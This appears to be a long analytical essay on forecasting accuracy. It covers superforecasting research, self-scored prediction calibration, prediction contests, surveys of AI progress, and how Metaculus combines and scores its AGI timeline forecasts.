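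Sandy Sillman, a superforecaster and retired atmospheric scientist, explained on Econlib why a tournament like IARPA's could not test forecasts of climate change. Any meaningful question would need at least ten years, and the tournament lasted four. IARPA did ask two climate-related questions, but they covered only the next few months. Sillman wrote that superforecasters "don't try to become climate scientists" and answered these questions partly by looking up the results of standard climate models.

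Evidence on longer-range forecasts is mostly discouraging. Tetlock's book says there is no evidence that anyone can predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", and that in his earlier study experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts five years ahead. *Long range subjective probability* later analysed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead, about things that change slowly and so are easier to predict. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Some long-range skill may therefore exist, but this evidence for it comes from specialists, whereas GJP had made its name with generalists.

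Tetlock was cautious about extending their use beyond this range. At EA Global, Labenz asked him whether someone deciding how much to care about an election should ask superforecasters how the result would change the risk of war with Iran or a nuclear exchange. Tetlock answered that superforecasting was not ready for such uses and would need a dedicated, politically diverse group, which did not yet exist.

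### Alexander's review

Scott Alexander's February 2016 review on Slate Star Codex is the best record of how a leading rationalist received *Superforecasting*. According to his summary of the book, superforecasters start from how often similar things have happened, break problems into parts, look for reasons they might be wrong, and revise in small steps. He called this "pretty much the same stuff" as the Sequences and much of what the Center for Applied Rationality taught. He concluded that the book would not be very useful to people who already knew the material, but would be great for those who needed a "high-status and official-looking book" to justify it. He looked forward to quoting Tetlock the next time a stranger on the internet called rationalists stupid.

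Readers asked whether Alexander was being too dismissive, since the book was evidence that the techniques worked. He added a note agreeing that this evidence was important, but said people who knew the techniques could get it faster from a study or a news article.

Alexander attributed the resemblance to Tetlock and Yudkowsky having drawn on the same research into cognitive biases. Their agreement is therefore not two independent discoveries. GJP tested some of the shared ideas on real events, but it tested only its own one-hour module, not the hundreds of essays in the Sequences or a workshop at the Center for Applied Rationality. Its best forecasters also did not follow Yudkowsky's arithmetic very closely. Alexander quoted the book on Minto, who made hundreds of updated forecasts without once using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

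Rationalists therefore already knew most of the advice, but it gained standing among them. Before 2015 they were already stating their credences as numbers, and a few were scoring their own predictions. Branwen had been starting forecasts from the rate of past accidents since at least 2011, and Alexander was publishing his predictions. After the book came out, they could defend these habits by citing a tournament that US intelligence had funded.

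Some practices were new. GJP's ranking turned a forecaster's score into a title that outsiders recognised, and people began to seek out forecasters with strong records, even for questions far from the subjects they had been scored on. PredictionBook had scored its users for years without either result. Combining forecasts with a weighted formula gave the communities an alternative to Hanson's markets. Funders also took an interest, beginning with a 2016 grant to Tetlock.

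Alexander was more careful with the term "superforecaster" than many who used it later. He pointed out that GJP had ranked its volunteers and given the name to the top 2%, not discovered that 2% of people are superforecasters. He saw no evidence of a gap between this group and the volunteers just below it. He was less careful about two other claims, which he repeated from the book and many people have repeated since.

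### Thirty per cent better than intelligence analysts

The more famous claim is that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts had access to classified information. David Ignatius reported it in a *Washington Post* column on 1 November 2013, attributing it to a participant in the project. People usually cite a later study for it, in which Seth Goldstein, an IARPA programme manager, and his colleagues compared GJP with a prediction market where intelligence analysts traded. The study used 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, and GJP's best method did 34.7% better than the market.

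Two members of the research consultancy Arb re-examined the study's comparison in an EA Forum post, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Misha_Yagudin, 2022). The study had combined the GJP forecasters' predictions using the weighting formula described above, but had combined the analysts' through a market with apparently few trades, which is a weaker method. The comparison therefore changed both the people and the method. Arb found that GJP's own prediction market had done about as well as the analysts' market, and that the plain average of GJP's forecasters had done notably worse. The Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), by the two people who run Arb, puts GJP's like-for-like advantage at 10%, which was not statistically significant. Most of the famous 30% advantage thus seems to have come from the formula.

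The pool was not made up of superforecasters either, although Arb's first version said it was. A commenter, Tim Oliver, objected that it contained thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. Arb replied by quoting a 2017 article by GJP's leaders, which cited Goldstein's study as showing that superforecasters had beaten the analysts by roughly 30%. The article was wrong. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only pool, and two of its executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, admitted that imprecise language on the company's website had added to the confusion. Tetlock had described the result more accurately in a seminar, saying that the project as a whole had beaten the analysts' market by 25% or 30%.

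Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler instead compared superforecasters with the analysts indirectly. The weighted pool had beaten the analysts, and the following year a market made up only of superforecasters did about as well as the weighted pool. Together, these results suggest that superforecasters would have beaten the analysts, but they come from different years and different questions. The executives also could not say where Ignatius got his figure, since fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when his column appeared. He may have seen results from an earlier year.

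The analysts' market may not have represented expert opinion. One commenter on Arb's review noted that analysts specialise, so someone who knows the Horn of Africa might have been trading on the price of the rouble as a break from work. That would make experts look less accurate than they are. But the traders were also volunteers from a much larger workforce, and *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019) suggests that they may have been unusually good with numerical forecasts, which would have the opposite effect.

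Better comparisons between forecasters and experts are rare, and they show only small differences. The Institute for Progress reported that in one project of 217 questions about infectious disease, experienced forecasters did about 3% better than the average expert, and experts who also had forecasting experience did best. Arb thought subject knowledge might matter more in machine learning and suggested looking for specialists who enjoy forecasting, though it was only 40% confident in this. One reader thanked Arb for correcting the belief that generalist forecasters are the most accurate source on almost any question, which the reader said had become "too much of a community shibboleth".

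### Rounding to the nearest five per cent

The second claim concerns precision. *Superforecasting* says that superforecasters lost accuracy when Mellers rounded their forecasts even to the nearest 5%, while ordinary forecasters lost little when she rounded theirs to the nearest 20%. Alexander took this to mean that when a superforecaster says 82%, the 2% is "actually doing good work". The result was welcome to people used to hearing complaints that precise probabilities are fake.

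The GJP research paper gives a different threshold from the book's. The team tried rounding forecasts to the nearest 5%, 10% and 33%. Superforecasters' scores became significantly worse when their forecasts were rounded to the nearest 10%, while other groups' scores became significantly worse only at 33%. Kokotajlo first repeated the book's version in his digest and later added a note that the right figure was probably 10%.

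Friedman and colleagues studied in more detail how rounding affects accuracy, using forecasts from 1,832 people on 380 questions. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into equal bins and moved every forecast to the middle of its bin. With two bins, for example, every forecast above 50% becomes 75%. They raised the number of bins until the typical loss of accuracy was too small to detect. For the average superforecaster this took 11.3 bins, each about nine percentage points wide. Rounding to the nearest 5% corresponds to about twenty bins. The number varied widely among superforecasters, so some probably did reach twenty.

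Rounding forecasts into two bins made the median question's Brier score 142% worse for superforecasters and 10% worse for untrained people working alone. With seven bins, the scores were 10% and 0.2% worse. The superforecasters' percentages are large partly because their original scores were so low. If someone gives a 2% chance to an event that doesn't happen, rounding her forecast to 25% raises her squared error from 0.0004 to 0.0625.

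The last few percentage points of precision may still have some value. Moving a well-calibrated forecast from p to q adds (q − p)² to its expected Brier score. Rounding to the nearest 5% moves a forecast by at most 2.5 points, so it adds at most about 0.0006, while superforecasters averaged 0.093 on the same scale. A loss that small would be very hard to detect with 380 questions. Superforecasters can tell 60% from 70%, and 82% may well be slightly better than 80%, but a difference that small rarely matters.

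Precision matters more near zero, because rounding a 1% risk to the nearest 5% turns it into 0%. Friedman and colleagues found that superforecasters' distinctions between 0% and 14% did improve their scores. Arguments about extinction often depend on telling 1% from 0.1%, but doing so barely changes a Brier score, so the study provides little evidence that anyone can do it.

### From geopolitics to AI

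Kokotajlo wrote his digest because AI Impacts wanted to make better forecasts about AI. He put the most stress on starting with the outside view, which means estimating from a comparison class before considering the details of the case. GJP had asked trained forecasters to note which parts of the training they were using when they explained a forecast. Only the use of comparison classes had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. Kokotajlo cautioned that this might be because questions with a good comparison class are easier.

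He acknowledged that the data covered geopolitical events a few years ahead at most, and did not directly show whether anyone could predict the arrival of advanced AI or whether reference classes would help. A superforecaster he interviewed guessed that the falling price of computer hardware was fairly easy to predict, but that the appearance of new technologies was very difficult to predict.

Kokotajlo nevertheless thought the practices looked like general ways of finding the truth. His main evidence was that people who did well on one kind of GJP question tended to do well on others, whatever the region or time span. This makes it reasonable to expect some of the skill to carry over, but all of those questions came from inside the tested range, so the pattern cannot show how quickly the skill fades outside it.

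To forecast more distant outcomes, Tetlock proposed what he called Bayesian question clustering. Experts name short-term events that would be more likely if the world were heading for a given outcome, and forecasters then predict those events. One of his examples at EA Global was widespread autonomous robotic warfare by 2025. The experts judged that a certain robot was 2.5 times as likely to complete an army navigation course by 2020 if the world was heading for such warfare as it was otherwise. Someone who began with a 20% chance of robotic warfare, or odds of 1 to 4, would move to odds of 2.5 to 4 if the robot succeeded, a probability of about 38%. Forecasters can build a track record on short-term questions like the one about the robot, but the 2.5 is an expert's opinion, and Tetlock said that he would not claim such figures were correct.

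The digest recommended using the outside view "far more than we would naturally be inclined". Two years later, Kokotajlo thought the concept was doing the community more harm than good. People had stretched the term to cover so many kinds of reasoning that he advised them to stop using it.

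## Yearly prediction lists and self-scored calibration, 2014–2026

Scott Alexander published his first yearly list of predictions in 2014, before *Superforecasting* came out. Each list gives probabilities for dozens of statements that will turn out true or false by the end of the year. When the year is over, he scores the predictions and plots the share that came true against the confidence he stated. If he is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Bryan Caplan posted the 2016 chart on Econlib (2017) and wrote that such scrupulous rationality "does approach the divine".

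### Alexander's results

Alexander made a hundred predictions for 2020. He gave a 50% chance to Donald Trump being re-elected, 90% to Boris Johnson remaining prime minister and 60% to his own trip to Alaska. He explains in Astral Codex Ten's *2020 Predictions* that he restates low probabilities as their opposites before counting, so a 10% chance of travelling abroad becomes a 90% chance of not doing so. The table combines the 2020 results with the 2016 counts, which a reader quoted on Econlib, and the counts in Astral Codex Ten's *Grading My 2021 Predictions*.

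| Stated confidence | 2016 | 2020 | 2021 | Three years together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 of 13 | 2 of 9 | 7 of 13 | 17 of 35 (49%) |
| 60% | 12 of 21 | 8 of 16 | 11 of 22 | 31 of 59 (53%) |
| 70% | 13 of 16 | 15 of 21 | 20 of 26 | 48 of 63 (76%) |
| 80% | 13 of 16 | 14 of 22 | 20 of 23 | 47 of 61 (77%) |
| 90% | 16 of 17 | 16 of 19 | 10 of 11 | 42 of 47 (89%) |
| 95% or more | 12 of 12 | not given | 8 of 8 | 20 of 20 (100%) |

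Over the three years combined, no confidence level is off by more than eight percentage points, which is a good record. Single years look more erratic. After 2016, a reader on Econlib thought Alexander should raise his confidence by 5% to 10% across the board. In 2020 he was overconfident at almost every level, so taking that advice would have made his calibration worse.

Gwern Branwen, one of PredictionBook's few regular users, published predictions on single subjects. His *‘forecasting’ directory* includes a 2013 piece on which Google products would close and a 2022 piece looking two years ahead from the language model GPT-3. Future Perfect, a Vox section that covers many of effective altruism's causes, makes yearly predictions. Zvi Mowshowitz, a former trader who blogs at Don't Worry About the Vase, gave his own probabilities for Alexander's 2021 questions. Prediction markets beat both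 of them, and Mowshowitz beat Alexander, although he had seen Alexander's probabilities first and could choose which ones to change.

### How much of the chart is noise

Suppose a perfectly calibrated person makes twenty independent predictions at 90%. She should expect two misses, but the chance of exactly k misses is

C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k predictions fail. This gives 12.2% for no misses, 27.0% for one, 28.5% for two and 19.0% for three. The remaining 13% is the chance that she gets sixteen or fewer right, and her chart will then suggest that her 90% really means 80% or less. If a chart has six points and each has a 13% chance of looking that bad, at least one of them will do so more than half the time.

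A small sample can also hide overconfidence. Someone whose 90% predictions come true only 80% of the time still has about a 21% chance of getting at least eighteen out of twenty right, and would then look perfectly calibrated or even underconfident. With twenty predictions, the standard error at 90% is nearly seven percentage points. Reducing it to two points requires 225 predictions, or about fourteen years at Alexander's rate of about sixteen 90% predictions a year.

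Calibration is even harder to check at extreme probabilities. Alexander made three predictions at 99% in 2016 and got all three right, but someone who is right only 90% of the time would also get all three right 73% of the time. His charts therefore can't show whether he can tell a 1% risk from a 10% risk, let alone from a 0.1% risk.

All these figures assume that the predictions are independent, and they rarely are. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, then n predictions are worth only

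n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones for estimating a success rate. Twenty predictions with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about four. Alexander attributed most of his misses in 2020 to two errors. He expected lockdowns to end much sooner than they did, and he did not foresee his dispute with the *New York Times* and its aftermath.

Alexander also argued, in partial defence, that a forecaster who knows that strange years happen, but not when, should look slightly underconfident in ordinary years and very overconfident in strange ones. This fits his own results, which were about 4% underconfident in 2019 and about 10% overconfident in 2020. But a few good calibration charts in a row can then be misleading, because someone who ignores the possibility of upheaval will look perfectly calibrated until one comes. People who expect AI to transform the world are predicting such an upheaval.

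### Choosing and judging one's own questions

More predictions would reduce the noise, but the author would still be choosing the questions and scoring the answers. Alexander throws out predictions that turn out to be confusing or that depend on something that never happened. About a quarter of the 2020 entries contain redactions, mostly because they concern his private life or his friends', so readers have to take his word for the results. I have found no sign of cheating, but these practices could bias the results even without it.

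Even honest forecasters tend to score themselves generously. Yglesias, a political blogger, predicted that Nancy Pelosi would announce plans to retire and marked himself correct, although she had only said that she would step down as Democratic leader. Future Perfect predicted that the Biden administration would set a social cost of carbon above $100 and gave itself partial credit, although the administration had only announced that it might. Both cases come from Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022* (2023), whose organisers marked both predictions wrong. Group discussion doesn't always settle how to score a prediction either. In LessWrong's *New Year's Prediction Thread (2014)*, someone gave a 30% chance that the *New York Times* would fire the science writer Nicholas Wade over a book about genetics and race. One reader reported that it had happened, and someone in the replies proposed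 amending the prediction.

Authors can also score well on calibration with easy questions, or with questions they know very little about. On his list for 2019, Alexander gave Kamala Harris, Bernie Sanders, Joe Biden and Beto O'Rourke a 20% chance each of leading the Democratic field at the end of the year. If any one of them led, a quarter of these predictions would come true, which is close to perfect calibration. Yet he had given Biden, the eventual nominee, the same chance as O'Rourke, a congressman who had just lost a Senate race.

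Alexander's readers argue every year about whether the 50% predictions mean anything. "Trump wins" and "Trump loses" express the same belief at 50%, but only one of them will come true, so the result depends on the wording. If Alexander had worded all nine of his 50% predictions for 2020 the other way round, he would have got seven right instead of two.

### The Astral Codex Ten contests

Most of these problems shrink when many people answer the same questions and someone else scores the answers. In January 2022, Alexander and two graduate students, Sam Marks and Eric Neyman, collected forecasts from 508 people on 71 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Russia would invade Ukraine, and ranked the entrants by logarithmic score. After a participant found scoring errors, the organisers gave prizes under both the original and the corrected results.

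After eight years of mostly respectable calibration charts, Alexander beat 54% of the entrants in his own contest, which made him about average. A rough calculation put Yglesias at the 46th percentile and Future Perfect at the 17th on the questions they had answered. Mowshowitz finished 54th out of 508, around the 90th percentile. LessWrong users did not do significantly better than other entrants, which disappointed Alexander. Many of those other entrants read his blog, so the comparison may understate the value of rationalist habits, but it does not support the idea that those habits make people better forecasters.

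The results for groups were closer to GJP's. The median superforecaster beat 84% of the field, and so did the plain average of all 508 entries. The average of the twelve superforecasters' forecasts reached the 97th percentile. Prediction markets reached the 99.5th on the 61 questions they had prices for, though traders could research as long as they liked, while entrants had five minutes a question.

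First place was a poor guide to skill. The winner, Ryan Kupyn, thought others were underrating the chance of a Russian invasion, and raised his forecasts on inflation and asset prices accordingly. He aimed for an unusual result because last place was no worse than second, and thought he would have done much worse than average if Russia had not invaded. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts, who came eighth, wrote on his entry that he was deliberately overconfident to improve his chance of winning.

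The second contest, with about 3,300 entrants and fifty questions, gave a better idea of how much of the success in the first had been luck. Five of the top fifteen from 2022 entered again, and Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) puts them at the 88th percentile on average, which is good but far from the top. Alexander also reached the 88th percentile, up from the 54th. Metaculus, whose forecast combines many users' estimates, reached the 99.5th, and Alexander concluded that most people who beat it do so by luck.

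A few people seem to be consistently excellent. Peter Wildeford, who helps lead two effective altruist organisations, finished 20th in 2022 and 65th among the 2023 entrants who forecast without seeing other people's predictions. He then came first of 2,975 in the 2025 contest, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419*. This agrees with GJP's finding that forecasting skill lasts, but the questions again ran for a year or less. The longest-range predictions Alexander has graded this way are the five-year ones he made in 2018 and marked in February 2023, according to Bayesian Investor's *5 Year Predictions* (2023).

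Metaculus now hosts the contest. Readers proposed all the questions for 2026, including some about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* also invites people to enter bots. One question was whether the United States would enact an AI safety statute or executive order during the year. A reader on Astral Codex Ten said his estimate ranged from 5% to 80% depending on how the judges would interpret the question.

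### Surveys of AI forecasts

The yearly format reached AI in earnest with a survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) counts 421 respondents, who could skip any question. They were not typical of the public, or of AI researchers. Half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened:

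| Question | Value when people forecast | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
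| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, given how much most of these scores changed within the year. The FrontierMath result, however, makes the respondents look more accurate than they were. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 raised the benchmark score from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. The near-perfect forecast of 40% came from combining the responses from before and after the announcement.

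Respondents did worse on AI's effects in the world. They underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure, and overestimated public concern about threefold. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time, though three questions are too few to prove much. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no result because OpenAI dropped the category.

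Some respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. The true figure fell within 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified and 58% of those for revenue. Each percentage comes from over a hundred people predicting a single outcome, so it has the same weakness as LessWrong's calibration question about Newton.

### From next year's benchmarks to human-level AI

The survey's respondents had been about right on benchmarks, and their median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2030. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI's development and helped run the survey, wrote in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that this would "naively" suggest that the world is roughly on track for 2030.

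However, respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmark questions, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). By the same reasoning, the world would be on track for their later dates too. Epoch AI points out that people can agree about next year's benchmarks but disagree about how well benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI. The target is also unclear, because Epoch's definition covers every task and seems to include robotics, while the AI Futures Project's covers only cognitive tasks.

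The Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows the same pattern, with experts, superforecasters and the public close together on a short-range question but up to nine years apart on a longer-range one. Both questions were about the longest software tasks AI will complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. Their median forecasts for the year AI would manage eight-hour tasks were 2030, 2028 and 2037, respectively.

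Yearly forecasts can still rule out some long-range views. Anyone who thought human-level AI was distant because they expected benchmark progress to stall in 2025 has a reason to reconsider. The results provide much less evidence about whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2045, and almost none about whether it would then kill everyone.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, predicted in January 2026 that by December AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By early March she thought this was much too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours because a model had already reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66.

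She had also named five tasks that she gave AI about an 80% chance of completing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. In August she scored them early in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), with help from two AI models. From the easier list, AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It had also settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, so she counted the harder task of writing a publishable mathematics paper as achieved in spirit, though readers doubted that AI could write up the work unaided. AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding. Overall, she thought milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

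Cotra did not think this meant she should raise her probabilities for more extreme outcomes. She had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Her January forecasts had included a 10% chance of nearly full automation of AI research by the end of 2026 and a 0.5% chance that humans would permanently lose control of some AI systems. A single year's outcome can barely test a probability as low as 0.5%.

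## Metaculus becomes the public venue for AI forecasts, 2015–2026

Metaculus, the website that now hosts Alexander's contest, opened in November 2015, the year GJP's tournament ended. The EA Forum's *Metaculus* entry lists the site's founders as the astrophysicist Anthony Aguirre, the cosmologist Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright. Anyone can join and forecast. Users compete for a public record of accuracy, and sometimes for prizes, but they don't bet. The site has relied partly on grants from effective altruist funders.

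Metaculus works much like GJP did. It uses proper scoring rules, lets people revise their forecasts while a question is open, gives recent forecasts more weight when it combines them, and keeps a record of everyone's results. In 2023 it published a second combined forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with good records and moved the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. GJP had used the same method, and its results gave people a reason to want a single forecast that combines hundreds of individual ones.

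The two projects differ most in their questions. IARPA wanted questions that would resolve within months, while Metaculus takes questions about almost anything and gives some of them until 2200 to resolve.

### Combining and scoring forecasts

On a yes-or-no question, each user enters a probability, which stands until they change or withdraw it. The site's community prediction is the median of everyone's latest forecasts, with more weight given to recent ones.

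Suppose five people have answered 10%, 15%, 20%, 40% and 50%, in that order. The plain median is 20%. With illustrative weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the weighted median is 40%, because that is where the running total of the weights, counted from the lowest forecast, passes half of 15. The weighting lets the community prediction respond to news even if most users never return to the question. Using a median also limits the effect of one person entering 99% as a joke.

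For a question with a numerical answer, each user draws a probability curve over a range of values and can leave some probability for results outside the range. The site averages the curves, again giving more weight to recent ones. The median that people quote is the value with half the total probability on each side. It may not be anyone's best guess. For example, if half the forecasters are sure that AGI will arrive before 2030 and the other half are sure it will arrive after 2050, the median can fall between those years, even though every forecaster has ruled that period out.

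The site's main accuracy measure is the peer score, which compares each forecaster with the others on the same question. Metaculus gives the formula for two competitors in its analysis of a 2026 tournament:

A's score against B = 100 × ln(a / b)

If forecasters A and B gave probabilities a and b to what actually happened, A's score against B is 100 × (ln a − ln b), the difference between their logarithmic scores multiplied by 100. A higher score is better. With more competitors, a forecaster's peer score is the average of her scores against each of the others. If an event happens after three people gave it 80%, 60% and 40%, the first beats the second by 29 points and the third by 69, so her peer score is 49. The second gets 6 and the third gets −55.

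The three scores add up to zero, as peer scores always do, so a hard question doesn't worsen everybody's score as it would with the Brier score. Like GJP, Metaculus also averages each forecaster's score over the time a question is open, which rewards people for being right early and for updating.

The community prediction averages a peer score of 14.8, meaning it typically gives about 16% more probability to the actual outcome than other users do. It has ranked among the top ten forecasters on the site in every two-year period since 2016. This is strong evidence for combining forecasts, but it comes only from questions that have resolved, which do not yet include any on when AGI will arrive.

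### Two questions about AGI

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, put the older of the site's two main AGI questions to its users on 18 January 2020. The question settles when someone announces a single system that can do four things, all easy for a typical college-educated person:

- hold a text conversation well enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a program that judges cannot tell from a human
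- work out what the pronouns in tricky sentences refer to
- do the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from pictures of the pages
- learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 of its rooms.

The system must also be able to explain what it is doing, so a developer can't simply bundle a chatbot with a game-playing program.

The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, opened in August 2020. It covers tasks that at least some humans can do. According to a copy of the question with the same title on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send text, images and audio and are trying to expose it. It also needs expert knowledge in many fields, high marks on difficult reasoning tests, and enough skill with a robot to build a detailed model car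 from instructions. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* described the model car only as "a car".

Both questions use criteria that a judge can check as a stand-in for general intelligence, and these could turn out to be too easy or too hard. Neither question is about whether AI can do most people's jobs, run a company or carry out research. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid system, unable to develop new abilities for itself, might pass. Traders on that very small market put the chance that the criteria are too weak at 76%.

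The opposite error seems just as likely. A question with several requirements resolves only when a system meets all of them and someone runs the tests and announces the result. An AI that did most office work would not count as general if nobody had connected it to a robot that could build the car. Something like this has already happened with the easier question. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) pointed out that language models were solving important open problems in mathematics by August 2026. Yet that summer, Metaculus forecasters still did not expect a "weakly general" system until September 2027.

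Many readers see the headline about a forecast but never the criteria behind it. The Decoder's headline promised "human-like AI" by 2026, based on the question about pronouns and a video game, though the article explained most of the tests. The communities used the same shorthand. A March 2023 post listed by the EA Forum is titled *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*. Metaculus encouraged this by including the words "date of artificial general intelligence" in the web address of the harder question. The number was also convenient for journalists because anyone could look it up on any day and it came from a site that scores forecasters, although the site had not scored anyone on this forecast.

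Metaculus has since tried another approach to subjects that are hard to define. *The State of Metaculus* (Metaculus, 2025) describes an index of how ready the world is for AGI, which combines forecasts on narrower questions. Each question has a weight, and a higher probability raises the index for some questions and lowers it for others. The narrower questions are easier to resolve, but someone still has to choose the weights.

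### How the dates moved

The table's figures up to 2023 come from The Decoder. The later ones come from Metaculus' own pages, including a December 2024 page for the easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and from Longterm Wiki's copy of the harder question.

| When people forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Median for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | not yet open |
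| 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | – | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Between 2022 and 2023, the median moved about 17 years earlier on the easier question and 26 years earlier on the harder one. The Decoder attributed this mainly to advances in language models, which are surely the main reason. But the easier question also grew from about 20 forecasters at first to 747 by 2023, so part of the drop may reflect new people with different views.

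A revision this large reflects poorly on the earlier forecasts. Forecasters who expect to move their predicted date earlier next year should do so now, so in principle they should never be able to predict the direction of their next revision. The record of a single question can't show whether a median that falls from 2050 to 2042 to 2026 means that AI repeatedly surprised forecasters or that they were slow to react to what they had already seen.

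Since 2023 the forecast dates have moved both ways. The median date for general AI moved later by more than three years between February and October 2025, then earlier by two and a half years by mid-2026. All of these dates lie well within the forecasters' uncertainty. In February 2025, the middle half of the probability on Metaculus ran from October 2026 to April 2038.

The range on Metaculus was still wide in mid-2026. The middle half ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI, and from March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI. About 1,800 people had forecast on the first question and 1,900 on the second. The Decoder had reported a median of January 2026 for weakly general AI, and that month passed with the question still open. This does not show that the forecast was wrong, because a median leaves a 50% chance that the event comes later.

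Far fewer people forecast on the site's questions about what happens after AGI. In mid-2026, 357 forecasters expected superintelligence about 28 months after weak AGI, and 168 forecasters gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI.

The extinction figure deserves very little weight because of how the site scores forecasts. Suppose one user believes the risk is 20% and enters that, while another enters 1%. If humans survive, the first user scores about 21 points less than the second (100 × ln(0.80/0.99) ≈ −21). If they don't, nobody receives any points. A user who cares only about her score should therefore enter the lowest number the site accepts, whatever she believes. Hanson's proposal for betting on science had the same flaw.

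### Is 0.207 a good score?

In 2023 critics examined Metaculus's record on resolved AI questions and said it was near chance. On the yes-or-no questions they used, the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.237, compared with 0.25 for predicting 50% every time.

Metaculus replied in May 2023 with an analysis by three of its staff. They wrote that the 0.237 score was based on only a small part of the site's AI questions. On all 64 yes-or-no AI questions that had settled, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users, the community prediction scored 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.182.

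They also argued that 0.25 is a better score than it sounds. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a probability of p still expects a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for an event with a 10% chance and 0.25 for one with a 50% chance. Even a perfect forecaster will therefore score worse than 0.207, on average, on questions whose probabilities lie between 29% and 71%. The staff then simulated results in which the community's average forecasts were exactly right, and the score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time by chance.

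The reply does refute the claim that the forecasts were no better than coin flips. A forecaster who answers every question with either 25% or 75% scores 0.0625 when she leans the right way and 0.5625 when she leans the wrong way. To average 0.207, she has to be right about 71% of the time, or on 45 or 46 of the 64 questions. Someone choosing between 25% and 75% at random would average 0.31, and would do as well as 0.207 about once in a thousand tries.

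The p(1 − p) argument is less convincing as a defence of the forecasts' quality. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so a forecaster with a mediocre score can always say that her questions were hard. A question that looks like 50% to one person may look like 90% to someone who knows more. In the site's own results, the Metaculus Prediction did 12% better than the community prediction by reweighting the same users' forecasts, so the community prediction was not using all the information in them.

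Saying 50% every time is also a very low bar, and the community probably had a smaller advantage over a forecaster who always gave the share of questions that settle as "yes". According to Metaculus, about 70% of the questions on the site's main feed settle as "no", so answering 30% to everything would score 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, almost the same as the community. AI questions may not follow the pattern of the whole site, however. If 40% of them settled as "yes", answering 40% to everything would score 0.24, and the community would look better by comparison.

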